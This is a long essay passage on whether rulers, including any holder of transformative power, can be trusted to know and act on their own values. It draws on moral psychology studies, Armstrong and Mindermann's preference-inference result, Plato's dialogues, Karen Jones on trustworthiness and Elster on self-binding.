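In his 2007 essay *Why Does Power Corrupt?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a reason why sincere people might become bad rulers. He imagines a young rebel in a prehistoric tribe who says that the old chiefs are corrupt and that he would govern for everyone's benefit. Other members are more likely to support him if he believes it, because people are good at spotting liars. Once he is chief, he will leave more descendants if he uses his position to favour himself and his family. Natural selection could therefore have favoured people who honestly intend to share power fairly but whose motives change once they have it. The rebel doesn't need to plan his betrayal, even unconsciously.

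If this is right, sincerity is almost no evidence that someone will rule well. It would also mean that power corrupts people because of how humans evolved, and that it would not corrupt every kind of mind. Yudkowsky later used the idea to defend a rule against seizing power even when doing so seems right.

Yudkowsky's explanation fits the Swiss leaders who abandoned their own standards, but so does a much simpler one. Most people have some selfish desires and hold them back partly because others would punish them. When the risk of punishment disappears, they act on those desires, without needing any evolved change in their motives. To support Yudkowsky's explanation over this one, researchers would have to show that gaining power changes people's motives even when their temptations and risk of punishment stay the same.

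His picture of prehistoric politics is also open to dispute. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that foraging bands usually kept would-be bosses in check by mocking, abandoning and occasionally killing them. A chief who exploited such a band might have left fewer descendants than one who restrained himself, so evolution could have favoured restraint. But restraint that evolved this way might depend on fear of retaliation, which a ruler with transformative power would not face.

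## How well people know their own values

A ruler who knew that power would probably change her could arrange in advance for somebody to stop her. But most of the Swiss leaders who gained power broke a standard they had endorsed a little earlier, and it's doubtful that many of them expected to. A ruler would need this kind of self-knowledge to be trustworthy, though it might not be enough.

Knowing one's own values can mean at least four things. The official with the mills may know what she professes, which is that children's welfare matters. She may know what moves her, such as her dislike of scenes with the mill owners. She may know what she would endorse after longer reflection with better information. And she may know what she will do when the owners visit on Friday. A person can be right about one of these and wrong about the rest. The official might correctly predict that she will sign,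 but sincerely and wrongly believe that she is doing it for the families. Psychologists have tested people's predictions of their own conduct most directly, because they can compare those predictions with what people do.

### Predicting one's own conduct

People tend to think they are more likely than their peers to act generously. Epley and Dunning (2000) noted in *Feeling "holier than thou"* that this leaves it unclear whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. They therefore asked Cornell University students to predict their own and other students' behaviour, and compared the predictions with what students did. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives the results of several such studies.

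| Act | Said they would do it | Thought others would | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in a game where betraying a partner pays | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

The students' guesses about each other were closer to the truth every time. In another experiment, they said they would give about half of a $5 fee to charity and expected others to give $1.80, but the average gift was $1.53. The gifts totaled $19.89, according to Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001), so probably only about 13 students actually faced the choice. In a further experiment, students could keep an easy task and leave a hard one to someone else. Many predicted that they would take the hard task, especially if the other person was a ten-year-old girl. Most of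 those who actually had to choose took the easy one, and they were just as likely to do so when the other person was the girl.

Someone might overestimate her generosity and still know herself better than others do. If everyone exaggerated equally, people who said they would vote would still be more likely to vote than people who said they wouldn't. But students who knew five facts about someone's view of an election predicted whether that person would vote almost as well as the person did. The students' predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with actual voting, compared with 0.51 for people's own predictions. Dunning also cites evidence that room-mates and parents predict how long students' romances will last better than the students do.

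He thinks people understand how circumstances affect behaviour but exempt themselves. In one study, students imagined a research assistant spilling a box of jigsaw pieces. They said they would be about 90% likely to help whether they were alone or in a group of three, but predicted that the share of others who helped would fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, the share who helped fell from 50% to 23%. The students were right about how being in a group affects other people, though even their estimates for others were much too high.

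The tendency to overestimate one's own generosity varies between cultures, so it is not a fixed feature of human minds. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, found that people from cultures that stress group harmony predicted their own generosity more accurately than people from cultures that stress independence. In one comparison, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give away. A week later, the Spanish children gave away about as many as they had predicted, while the British children gave away many fewer.

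A wrong prediction about her own behavior doesn't always show that someone is wrong about her values. A student who meant to buy a daffodil may have left her purse at home. But a ruler who promises to resist temptation is predicting her own conduct, and this evidence suggests that her subjects could predict it better by asking how most people behave in her position.

### The moral self-image

Most people describe themselves as honest and fair, and the average person as much less so. Part of this difference is reasonable, because people know less about the average person than about themselves and so should rate the average person more cautiously, nearer the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, tried to measure how much of the difference this caution could justify. They analysed ratings from 270 online participants, who said how well 30 traits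 described themselves and the average person, and how desirable each trait was. The traits concerned morality (such as "honest" and "deceptive"), ability or sociability.

On the moral traits, participants' ratings of themselves rose by 0.76 points for each step up the seven-point desirability scale, but their ratings of the average person rose by only 0.21. Participants rated their own morality very similarly, so each person's self-ratings predicted the group's average well, with a coefficient of 0.85. Anyone who used herself as a guide to others should therefore have given the average person a slope about 85% as steep as her own. A slope of 0.21 for the average person would fit a slope of about 0.21/0.85, or 0.25, for herself. Caution about strangers can't account for the half-point difference between that and the actual 0.76.

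People differed more in how sociable they said they were, and the coefficient was only 0.52. The slope for the average person was 0.30, which would fit a slope of about 0.57 for oneself, and the actual slope was 0.56. By this measure, 90% of participants inflated their moral traits, 81% their abilities and 50% their sociability. If nobody were biased and the errors were random, we would expect about 50%.

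This shows that people's views of themselves and others are inconsistent, but not which view is wrong. The participants may have been as honest as they said and too harsh about everyone else. Tappin and McKay suggest that such harshness could be useful, because trusting a dishonest stranger may do more harm than distrusting an honest one. Epley and Dunning's experiments suggest instead that people misjudge themselves, since students' predictions about themselves were less accurate than their predictions about others. Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* reports Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley's finding that people think themselves less evil than others rather than more saintly.

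### What friends and relatives see

Researchers can't measure moral character directly, but they can compare people's views of themselves with the views of those who know them. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin collected self-ratings from 800 people and ratings of them by 958 friends, relatives and others who knew them well. For most non-moral traits, the two sets of ratings correlated at between 0.5 and 0.7. For general morality, the correlations in the study's two samples were 0.15 and 0.10, neither distinguishable from zero, a result the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel highlighted in a blog post, *I'm Morally Good Enough Already, Thanks!* (2019). People agreed more with those who rated them about compassion and responsibility than about honesty, fairness and loyalty.

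The friends' ratings may be much of the problem. They averaged about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the self-ratings, and when nearly everyone is rated near the top of the scale, the ratings can't distinguish good people from bad. Participants had also chosen their own raters. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, observe that the best judge would be someone who knows you well but doesn't particularly like you. Such people are hard to find, especially for a ruler surrounded by courtiers.

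Other studies give a mixed picture. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports moderately high agreement between well-acquainted pairs about how honest, humble and prone to guilt each was. But *Influence of peers' actual appraisals on moral self-representations of Chinese adolescents* found a correlation of only 0.24 between teenagers' views of themselves and their peers' views of them. The teenagers' self-image correlated at 0.73 with what they *believed* their peers thought, so they were apparently unaware of much of the disagreement. In her 2021 talk *Personality Evaluated*, Sun compared 217 people's accounts of their behaviour with audio recordings of their daily lives. Listeners to the recordings didn't necessarily agree when people thought they were being kind. The speakers may have had their intentions in mind, which a recording leaves out.

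Sun and Schwitzgebel raise the possibility that morally worse people rate themselves more highly. People who understand sexism, for example, may notice traces of it in themselves that people who have never thought about it would miss. In a study they cite, prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on every prosocial trait except obeying the law. Nobody knows how common this is, but it would make a candidate's sincere opinion of her own goodness useless for choosing a ruler. Candidates also have a motive to exaggerate. People who took a personality test when applying for a job rated themselves 0.86 standard deviations fairer than people who took it for research.

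### Defending answers they never gave

It seems much easier for people to know what they profess, since they only have to remember what they said. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this with a trick borrowed from stage magic. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight terrorism.

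The first page of the survey had a slip of paper lightly glued over part of it. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed different statements. The researchers then asked them to read out three of their answers and explain them. Two of the three statements now meant the opposite of what they had before, but the ratings beside them were unchanged. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed to.

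Participants corrected just under half of these reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the question. But 69% of participants accepted at least one, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once, as judged by three raters who didn't know the original answers. The average undetected reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points, and participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original answers were at the very ends of the scale. They were better at spotting reversals of their stronger answers, but those who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest.

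Some participants may have trusted the answers on the page more than their memory and then defended them out of politeness. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy, and they asked everyone afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. Even so, someone can argue for a view for a minute without adopting it. The experiment shows that a fluent, sincere-sounding defence of a moral position is poor evidence that the speaker held it five minutes earlier. A ruler whose staff draft her speeches could easily end up defending convictions that began as someone else's.

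### What moves people

Researchers first used the same trick with faces. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed women, then sometimes handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated the effect in various areas, and that people sometimes come to prefer the option they had rejected.

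In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) survey evidence that people know little about what they want, starting with the face experiment. They worry that nobody could give a very powerful machine an accurate list of human values. In that experiment, some participants said they had chosen a woman for her smile, although the woman they had really chosen looked solemn. The survey also describes a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. When researchers showed the word "walk" to the right half only, he got up and left. The left half, which controls speech, had not seen the word, but he readily explained that he wanted a drink from the fridge. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people infer their own desires, much as they infer other people's, and are often wrong.

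Some of their evidence now looks weaker. They report that a smell too faint to notice can change people's moral judgements. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined many experiments on whether unrelated disgust makes moral judgements harsher. They found a very small effect, which disappeared when they allowed for unpublished studies that found no effect. The split-brain case is striking but may not apply to most people, whose brains are intact. The face experiment supports the conclusion best, but it concerns snap judgements about strangers, and someone who has wanted to be a doctor for ten years probably has a better idea of their reasons.

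### Batson's coin

Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied motives that people have good reason to hide from themselves. For *In a Very Different Voice* (1997) and *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), they told each participant to divide two tasks between themselves and another person, who was fictitious. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and had no reward. The researchers said the other person would think chance had decided who got which task. In the best-known version, they also said that most people thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance at the better task, for example by flipping a coin. They then left the participant alone with a coin.

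About half the participants flipped the coin. Most of those who didn't flip it gave themselves the better task, but so did 85% to 90% of those who flipped it. A fair coin would have given the better task to only half of them. To reach 85%, about 70% of the people who lost the toss must have ignored the result or found a reason to flip again. They nevertheless rated their decision as more moral than did people who had taken the better task without flipping. Labelling the sides of the coin so that nobody could be confused about who had won made little difference.

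Batson called this moral hypocrisy, the desire to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. Since participants were alone, many of them were apparently trying to appear moral to themselves. They knew what was fair and could have predicted that they would like the raffle tickets, but they seem to have missed that their wish for the tickets, rather than fairness, determined their choice. More recently, *Being good to look good* reported that people who claim a strong moral character and care a lot about their reputation judge others more harshly than themselves.

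In another of the 1999 experiments, some participants made the decision facing a mirror, which psychologists had long used to make people compare their behaviour with their standards. Among those who flipped the coin, about 85% took the better task when there was no mirror, but only half did when there was one, the proportion expected from a fair coin.

The evidence for the coin result is better than the evidence for the mirror. Economists and psychologists have since run many experiments in which people privately roll a die or flip a coin and report the result for money. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 of them, with more than 44,000 participants. People cheated, but on average they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Batson's participants look much worse, perhaps because nobody had told them to obey the coin.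 They could overrule it without lying, just as a ruler can consult a committee and then ignore it without lying.

The mirror result depends on roughly a dozen coin-flippers in each group. If six of twelve people take the better task, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Findings from samples that small have often disappeared in larger tests, as several findings about power did, so this result is too uncertain to justify relying on mirrors as a remedy.

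Even if the effect is real, it is narrow. The mirror made people notice whether they were meeting a standard that the instructions had just given them, but it didn't help them work out what they valued or whether the standard was right. An official who sincerely thinks labourers' children deserve less schooling could sign the order in front of a mirror and believe she was doing her duty. The participants also didn't choose whether to face a mirror, whereas a ruler could have it removed if she disliked what she saw.

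### The bias blind spot

People mostly notice such errors in others, which makes it hard to guard against their own. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described common biases to Stanford students and other Americans, who said that these affected them less than the average person. In one study, the researchers asked students to compare themselves with their peers on various qualities, then explained that people tend to rate themselves too highly. When asked whether their ratings had been accurate, only about a quarter of those who had rated themselves above average said they might have been too generous. The others said that their ratings had been objective or even too modest.

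The usual explanation is that people judge others by their actions and themselves by introspection. When the official asks herself whether the mill owners' hospitality influenced her, she doesn't feel that it did, so she concludes that it didn't. But bias rarely produces such a feeling, so she probably wouldn't feel influenced even if she had been.

Intelligence doesn't protect people from the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than others. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, asked people how likely they and others were to make several classic reasoning errors, and also tested whether they made them. People with higher cognitive ability had blind spots as large as everyone else's, and if anything slightly larger. Clever people do avoid some of these errors more often, so they have some grounds for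 thinking themselves less biased. But participants who recognised that they were as biased as other people were no better at avoiding the errors. A person can admit to being biased in general without knowing which of her judgements to change.

Teaching people about bias has had mixed results. Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler found in 2007 that after reading about how much of the mind's work is unconscious, people no longer claimed to be less biased than others. But in 2015, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues reported that people with larger blind spots about their own biases took less notice of advice and learned less from training meant to reduce bias. Such training may therefore be least effective for the rulers who need it most.

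### Why behaviour alone can't settle the matter

Even if introspection is unreliable, observers can't replace it by inferring people's values from their behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such inference requires further assumptions. They were writing about AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer.

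Suppose Anna smokes twenty cigarettes a day. She may be content, because she values the pleasure more than the years of life she will probably lose. Or she may value her health more but be too weak-willed to stop. She would need opposite kinds of help in these two cases, even though she smokes the same amount in both.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function *R*, which records how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases and weaknesses. The result is a policy *π*, which lists what she would do in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. Even an observer who knows *π* perfectly cannot deduce *R* from it, because for any values there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour.

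| How Anna decides | What she values | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| She always chooses what she values most | Smoking more than health | Smokes |
| She gives in to temptations that are close at hand | Health more than smoking | Smokes |
| She always chooses what she values least | Not smoking, above everything | Smokes |

The last Anna is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the usual scientific preference for simple explanations doesn't rule her out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. A perfectly rational Anna who values doing whatever she in fact does takes hardly more code than the list of her behaviour. So does an Anna who does the opposite of what she wants, since a couple of minus signs turn one into the other. A realistic explanation has to be longer, because it must include which temptations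 overcome her, how strongly and when, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

The mistake could be serious. Suppose an observer takes charge of Anna's life and assumes nothing about how rational she is. Whatever plan he chooses, some set of values that fits her behaviour makes it at least half as bad as the worst mistake he could have made.

What Anna tells us about her values is also behaviour that we have to interpret. If she hides her cigarettes from herself and tells her friends that she wishes she could stop, we conclude that she is weak-willed, but a contented smoker might do both to please her doctor. We treat calm, repeated regret as a sign of what someone values because we assume that it usually is one. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and don't object to them. They point out that people often agree about when others are being irrational, so people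 must share many of these assumptions, and that a few good ones might be enough to work out the rest. They prove only that the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

This limits what anyone can learn from a ruler's record. The official who signed the school order from weakness and the one who signed it because she thought labourers' children mattered less could have signed identical papers for twenty years. To tell them apart, we have to decide how much to trust their explanations, and the evidence from the park and the photographs suggests caution. Either official would have the same difficulty looking back on her own career, because some of the reasons she remembers may be ones she thought of later.

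### What people would endorse after reflection

People's knowledge of what they would want after careful thought is the hardest part of self-knowledge to test, because nobody has finished thinking. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. They suggest that her real values are those she would have if she knew more and had more of the desires she wants to have. They also speculate that some of people's inconsistency comes from older, habit-driven systems in the brain, and that beneath it there might be a more consistent set of values that reflection would uncover.

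There is little sign yet that reflection gives people a stable view of their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 1974 experiments in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Other researchers have changed people's answers about their own values just by asking the questions in a different order. People may improve their views by changing them in response to an argument, but answers that depend on the order of the questions are unlikely to come from deep reflection.

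People nevertheless expect their true selves to be good. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, about 800 people rated the goodness of their own "true self" at 82.8 on average and that of other people's at 71.8. They also don't seem eager to check. When Sun and Goodwin asked people to choose their three most important goals from a list of 21 ways to improve themselves, only 3% included becoming a more moral person, compared with the 14% expected if they had picked at random. Most preferred goals such as being less anxious or more productive, and those who already thought highly of their own morality were the least interested in improving it.

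## Whether self-knowledge makes a ruler trustworthy

Even if most people know their own values poorly, a few may know them well, and an old philosophical tradition holds that those few are the people fit to govern. A classic text in this tradition is Plato's *Alcibiades 1* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), in which Socrates talks to Alcibiades, a rich and handsome Athenian of about twenty who is about to enter politics and will accept nothing less than absolute power.

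Scholars disagree about whether Plato wrote the *Alcibiades I*. Benjamin Jowett, a Victorian translator, left the question open because Aristotle never cites the dialogue and because its Socrates and Alcibiades seemed less fully drawn than those in Plato's *Symposium*. Werner (2013), in *The Self-Seeing Soul in the Alcibiades I*, finds the case for Plato's authorship convincing.

### "Know thyself"

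Socrates asks what Alcibiades will advise the Athenians about, and Alcibiades says war and peace. To do that he has to know when a war is just, but he can't say who taught him about justice or when he looked into it for himself. He suggests that he picked it up from people in general, as he picked up Greek. Socrates answers that they can teach Greek because they agree about it, but they don't agree about justice. Alcibiades is therefore ignorant without knowing it. Werner explains that Socrates thinks this is dangerous in politics, because people who believe they know something act on it and don't defer to anyone who knows better.

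Socrates urges him to follow the inscription at Delphi, "Know thyself", and later gives an argument for doing so before he governs anyone:

1. Someone who does not know himself does not know what belongs to him.
2. Someone who does not know what belongs to him does not know what belongs to other people.
3. Someone who is ignorant of other people's affairs is ignorant of the affairs of states.
4. So he will make mistakes in government, and will make himself and the people he acts for wretched.

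The second step is hard to accept. Socrates had admitted a little earlier that doctors and farmers know useful things without knowing themselves. He takes this back by claiming that a single art covers oneself, one's belongings and whatever belongs to those, but he doesn't argue for this claim. Jowett complained that the arguments that reform Alcibiades are not convincing, and this one supports his complaint. Even if every step held, the argument would show only that a ruler needs self-knowledge, not that self-knowledge is enough, since Alcibiades could understand himself completely and still know nothing about grain prices.

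Socrates gets further because he means more by self-knowledge than we usually do. He equates it with temperance, Lamb's word for the Greek *sōphrosynē*, which covers both self-control and good sense. Werner thinks it has a personal part, which is knowing one's own ignorance, desires and character, and a universal part, which concerns something divine that all souls share. Anyone who had all of this would already be a fairly good person, so it wouldn't be surprising if she ruled well. But a ruler who only knows accurately what she values doesn't have self-knowledge in Socrates' sense.

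The dialogue also contains an argument against unchecked rule. Socrates says that an eye can see itself only in a mirror or in the pupil of another eye, and that a soul that wants to know itself must likewise look at another soul. Werner takes this to mean philosophical conversation, in which someone else can show us what we are like. Socrates later imagines a sick man who knows no medicine but has a despot's power, so that nobody dares even to reprove him, and who will probably ruin his health. Nobody is likely to show such a despot what he is like, either. If Socrates is right about how people come to know themselves, even a ruler who knew himself very well when he took absolute power would probably lose that self-knowledge.

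Socrates therefore tells Alcibiades to seek virtue, not despotic power, and says that until he is virtuous he is better off being governed by someone better. Alcibiades promises to start at once. Socrates hopes he will keep it up, but fears that the power of the city may overcome them both. Ancient readers knew that Alcibiades later talked Athens into invading Sicily in 415 BC, an expedition that ended in disaster, and that he then fled to Sparta and advised it on how to beat the Athenians.

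### A society of people who know their limits

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates examines a similar idea and reaches a less favorable conclusion. Critias, Charmides' guardian, defines temperance as self-knowledge, by which he means knowing what one knows and what one doesn't.

Socrates imagines a society governed entirely by this kind of temperance. Nobody could fool others by pretending to be a ship's pilot, a doctor or a general. People would be healthier, voyages and wars would be less dangerous, and everyone would have better shoes. But he isn't convinced that they would be happy, and he asks Critias which kind of knowledge would make them happy. Critias rejects draughts and arithmetic, thinks knowledge of health is more likely, and settles on knowledge of good and evil. Socrates protests that Critias has been leading him in a circle. Without knowledge of good and evil, he says, doctors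 would still cure people and generals would still save lives in war, but none of it would be "well and beneficially done".

The official from the first section would fit easily into this society. If she knew the limits of her knowledge, she would leave the machines to engineers and the accounts to accountants. Her mills might be the best run in the country and still employ fourteen-year-olds.

Critias objects that knowledge of what one knows would be useful because it would preside over all other knowledge, including knowledge of good and evil. Socrates replies that it still wouldn't produce the benefit itself, just as it wouldn't produce health, which is the work of medicine. He seems to dismiss the objection too quickly. An official who realised that she knew little about justice could look for somebody who knew more, which would be a benefit. But she would have difficulty recognising such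 a person. Socrates argued earlier that only someone with some medical knowledge can tell a doctor from a quack, and telling a wise adviser from a merely plausible one probably requires some moral knowledge too.

The dialogue ends with a joke about force, in which Charmides says he will make Socrates teach him, on Critias's orders, and Socrates answers that no man alive could resist him. In 404 BC the real Critias became leader of the Thirty, a group of oligarchs who killed about 1,500 people in Athens in less than a year. Charmides held office under them.

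### What a self-aware ruler would still need

In a modern form, the argument for trusting a ruler who knows her own values needs at least four premises:

1. She will act on the values she knows she has.
2. Those values are good.
3. They fit the values of the people she rules, or at least include respect for them.
4. Power will not change them.

If all four premises were true, much of the case for distrusting her would disappear, though she would still have to get her facts right.

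Self-knowledge gives some support to the first. If the official doesn't realise how much she dislikes upsetting the mill owners, she will make promises about schooling that she can't keep, and understanding herself better might stop her. But self-knowledge is no guarantee, because the weak-willed official knows what she values and signs anyway.

It doesn't support the second. Someone who discovers after years of thought that she cares more about order than about mercy has learned a fact about herself, but not whether she ought to care more about order. This might be disputed by a constructivist such as Street, for whom a ruler who knew which of her values would withstand her own scrutiny would know what she had reason to do. But the coherent Caligula could know that too, and it wouldn't make his subjects any safer.

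As for the third premise, Dawes's calculation showed that a ruler's own preferences are only weak evidence about other people's. A ruler who knows exactly what she wants, and why, might even project her preferences onto others more confidently. Knowing her present values also does not tell her what they will be after ten years of absolute power. If she knows that she is easily flattered, that is relevant to the fourth premise, but it is a reason for other people to keep a check on her.

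A ruler whose values include humility, respect for other people's wishes and a fear of being corrupted would be safer than most, as a defender of self-knowledge could point out. But the values themselves make her safer, and she would be nearly as safe if she had never noticed them.

### A tyrant, a fanatic and an administrator

A tyrant might know that he enjoys being feared, have thought about why, expect to go on enjoying it, and run his government accordingly. He would satisfy the first premise better than most real politicians do, and perhaps the fourth as well, since he is already so corrupt that power could hardly make him worse. His subjects might be better off if he deceived himself, because a tyrant who needed to think of himself as kind would have to avoid the cruelties he couldn't explain away.

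A sincere fanatic is harder to guard against, because her conscience is clear and she can truthfully say that she wants nothing for herself. Maximilien Robespierre is the usual historical example. His admirers called him the Incorruptible, and at the height of his influence he lodged in a carpenter's house. In 1791 he argued for abolishing the death penalty, but by 1794 he was defending the Terror, in which revolutionary courts condemned about 17,000 people to death. He shared power with the rest of his committee, and nobody can know how well he understood himself. But he stated his principles openly and acted on them, and greater insight into his motives might not have saved anyone unless it had made him doubt those principles.

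Suppose an administrator has never worked out what she values and would give a muddled answer if asked. She reads the reports, consults the families before she changes the school-leaving age, listens to people who know more than she does, and leaves office when her term ends. Although she knows herself least, most of us would rather live under her than under either of the other two.

Her example does not clearly support giving someone transformative power, however. Her good habits depend partly on her office, where colleagues expect her to consult and a successor is waiting. With absolute power, she would have to keep up those habits by herself while deciding questions for which no procedure exists. She would then need at least enough self-knowledge to recognize when a question was beyond her ability.

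### Knowing where others can count on you

The philosopher Karen Jones makes this kind of self-knowledge part of full trustworthiness. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of an article she published in 2012, she first defines basic trustworthiness. A person has it towards someone in a given area of life if she is competent in that area and would treat the fact that the other person is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. That reason can be outweighed, but not easily.

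Jones doesn't count people who act only from fear or self-interest as trustworthy. She borrows an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an army officer lends regimental funds to a merchant called Trifonov and both profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies they ever had an arrangement. He had seemed to respond to the officer's reliance on him, but he was only protecting a source of income. A ruler who looks after her people because she needs their taxes and soldiers is in Trifonov's position, and her people will find this out when she no longer needs them.

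According to the published definition that Alfano and Huijts quote in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, a richly trustworthy person can be counted on in at least some area and can reliably signal to others where that is. Jones argues that such a person has to keep assessing her own competence, so that she neither claims abilities she lacks nor hides those she has. On this account, an official who could not judge what schooling labourers' children needed would have to recognise this and say so. Somebody else could then take charge of the schools.

 

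Jones requires a trustworthy person to know her own competence and limits, but a ruler can know these and still have terrible values. Jones in fact denies that trustworthiness is a virtue. If a spy joins a genocidal army, some people count on him to help with the killing and others count on him to stop it. He can be trustworthy to one side only by betraying the other. The official has a milder version of this problem, because both the mill owners and the families are counting on her, and self-knowledge isn't enough to decide whom she should disappoint.

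Jones's account also makes it doubtful that anyone could be trustworthy as a ruler of everything. Human competence is patchy, so people are trustworthy in particular areas and towards particular people. Alfano and Huijts add that more errors creep in as information about what others need passes through more people, and that even a person who knows those needs perfectly may not be moved by them. Jones expects people to need help in assessing themselves. She says that friends show us our strengths and limitations, and that certification boards and watchdogs can help too. A ruler who had frightened off her friends and abolished the watchdogs would have lost most of the means of knowing her limits, like the despot whom nobody dares to reprove.

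### Being predictable

A ruler who knows her values can tell people what they are, which helps people plan even if they dislike those values. A merchant who knows that the ruler hates foreign trade can invest in something else, but couldn't safely invest in anything under a capricious ruler.

If a ruler knows her own values and tells people what they are, people have grounds for relying on her, which is less than trusting her. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk without trusting him, and a tyrant who enjoys being feared may be just as predictable. Predicting what a ruler will do is most useful to people who can avoid the effects, and transformative power may make that impossible. She also has to describe herself honestly, and a ruler with unpopular values has a strong reason not to. If she does, she also tells people who want to manipulate her what she cares about.

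### Ulysses and his crew

A ruler who knows her weaknesses could also protect other people from them in advance. The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He told his crew to tie him to the mast and not to release him however much he begged, and he blocked their ears with wax.

The political theorist Jon Elster has studied such arrangements for decades. In *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he says that people bind themselves against passion, changes in their preferences, and time-inconsistency, which is the tendency to abandon a plan when the time comes to carry it out. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists. The official could give someone else the power to sign school orders, or publicly promise to resign if she ever signed one.

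This is a better use of self-knowledge than the four-premise argument, because it starts from the ruler's faults. It also requires little introspection. People predict others' conduct better than their own, so the official could ask how often people in her position give in to lobbying and assume that she is no different. A ruler who was proud of her self-knowledge might see less need to bind herself in advance.

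In his chapter on constitutions, Elster quotes Spinoza, who thought that kings did the same as Ulysses when they told their judges to ignore any later command that broke the law. A judge who refuses such a command is obeying the king's lasting decree. Spinoza also mentions the Persian kings, who could not repeal their own laws, and cites the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel. The story in that chapter is less encouraging than Spinoza suggests, because the rule also stops a king from correcting a bad law. Officials who want to destroy Daniel flatter King Darius into decreeing that anyone who prays to any god or man but him in the next thirty days will be thrown to the lions. Darius is horrified when he sees what he has done to Daniel, but he can't repeal the decree.

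Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story they can tell easily, because the goddess Circe has warned Ulysses about the Sirens and everyone knows what the song does. The official's staff would find it harder. Suppose she takes office believing that labourers' children need little schooling, and has her staff swear to enforce the mill order even if she later turns soft. A year in the mill towns changes her mind, and she begs them to stop. To them she sounds just like Ulysses at the mast. Binding oneself in advance can therefore prevent a ruler from correcting a mistake as well as from giving in to weakness.

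Ulysses's crew must also be able to disobey him. In Cato Unbound's *Can an Omnipotent Government Make a Rock Bigger Than It Can Lift?* (2008), Michael Munger observes that before Ulysses can bind himself to the mast, he has to commit to rewarding disobedience. His men must believe that he won't punish them for ignoring his order to untie him, as he would for any other disobedience. Ulysses gives up some power and is better off for it. Munger compares this with the English government, which could borrow freely to pay for its army and navy. Lenders are wary of an absolute monarch because he can refuse to repay them, so a ruler who can't refuse may get better terms.

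A ruler with transformative power can cancel any limits she announces for herself if nobody can safely refuse her orders. Self-knowledge may well lead a good ruler to let other people refuse her, but then she is no longer unchecked, and her subjects are relying on those people as well as on her.

Elster has become more sceptical about the comparison with politics. In the preface to his book, he says a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip influenced him: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view that constitutions are essentially a form of self-binding. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. The founders of a regime likewise usually decide what their successors and opponents may do, and they often control what those people may hear.

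### A rule against seizing power

People bind themselves only if they expect to go wrong, so someone who is certain that her rule would be good for everyone won't bind herself. Yudkowsky addresses this case in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*. If his evolutionary explanation of why power corrupts is right, a person's feeling that she ought to take over is poor evidence that she ought to. She is running on what he calls "corrupted hardware", and the conclusions she reaches with it will look to her like plain facts.

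Yudkowsky therefore recommends a rule that sounds paradoxical: for the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He chooses "would" over "seems as if it would" because people would answer the weaker wording by saying that in their case the benefit is real. He still holds that consequences determine what is right, but he thinks that people whose judgement is biased in a known direction will get better consequences by following the rule than by judging each case for themselves.

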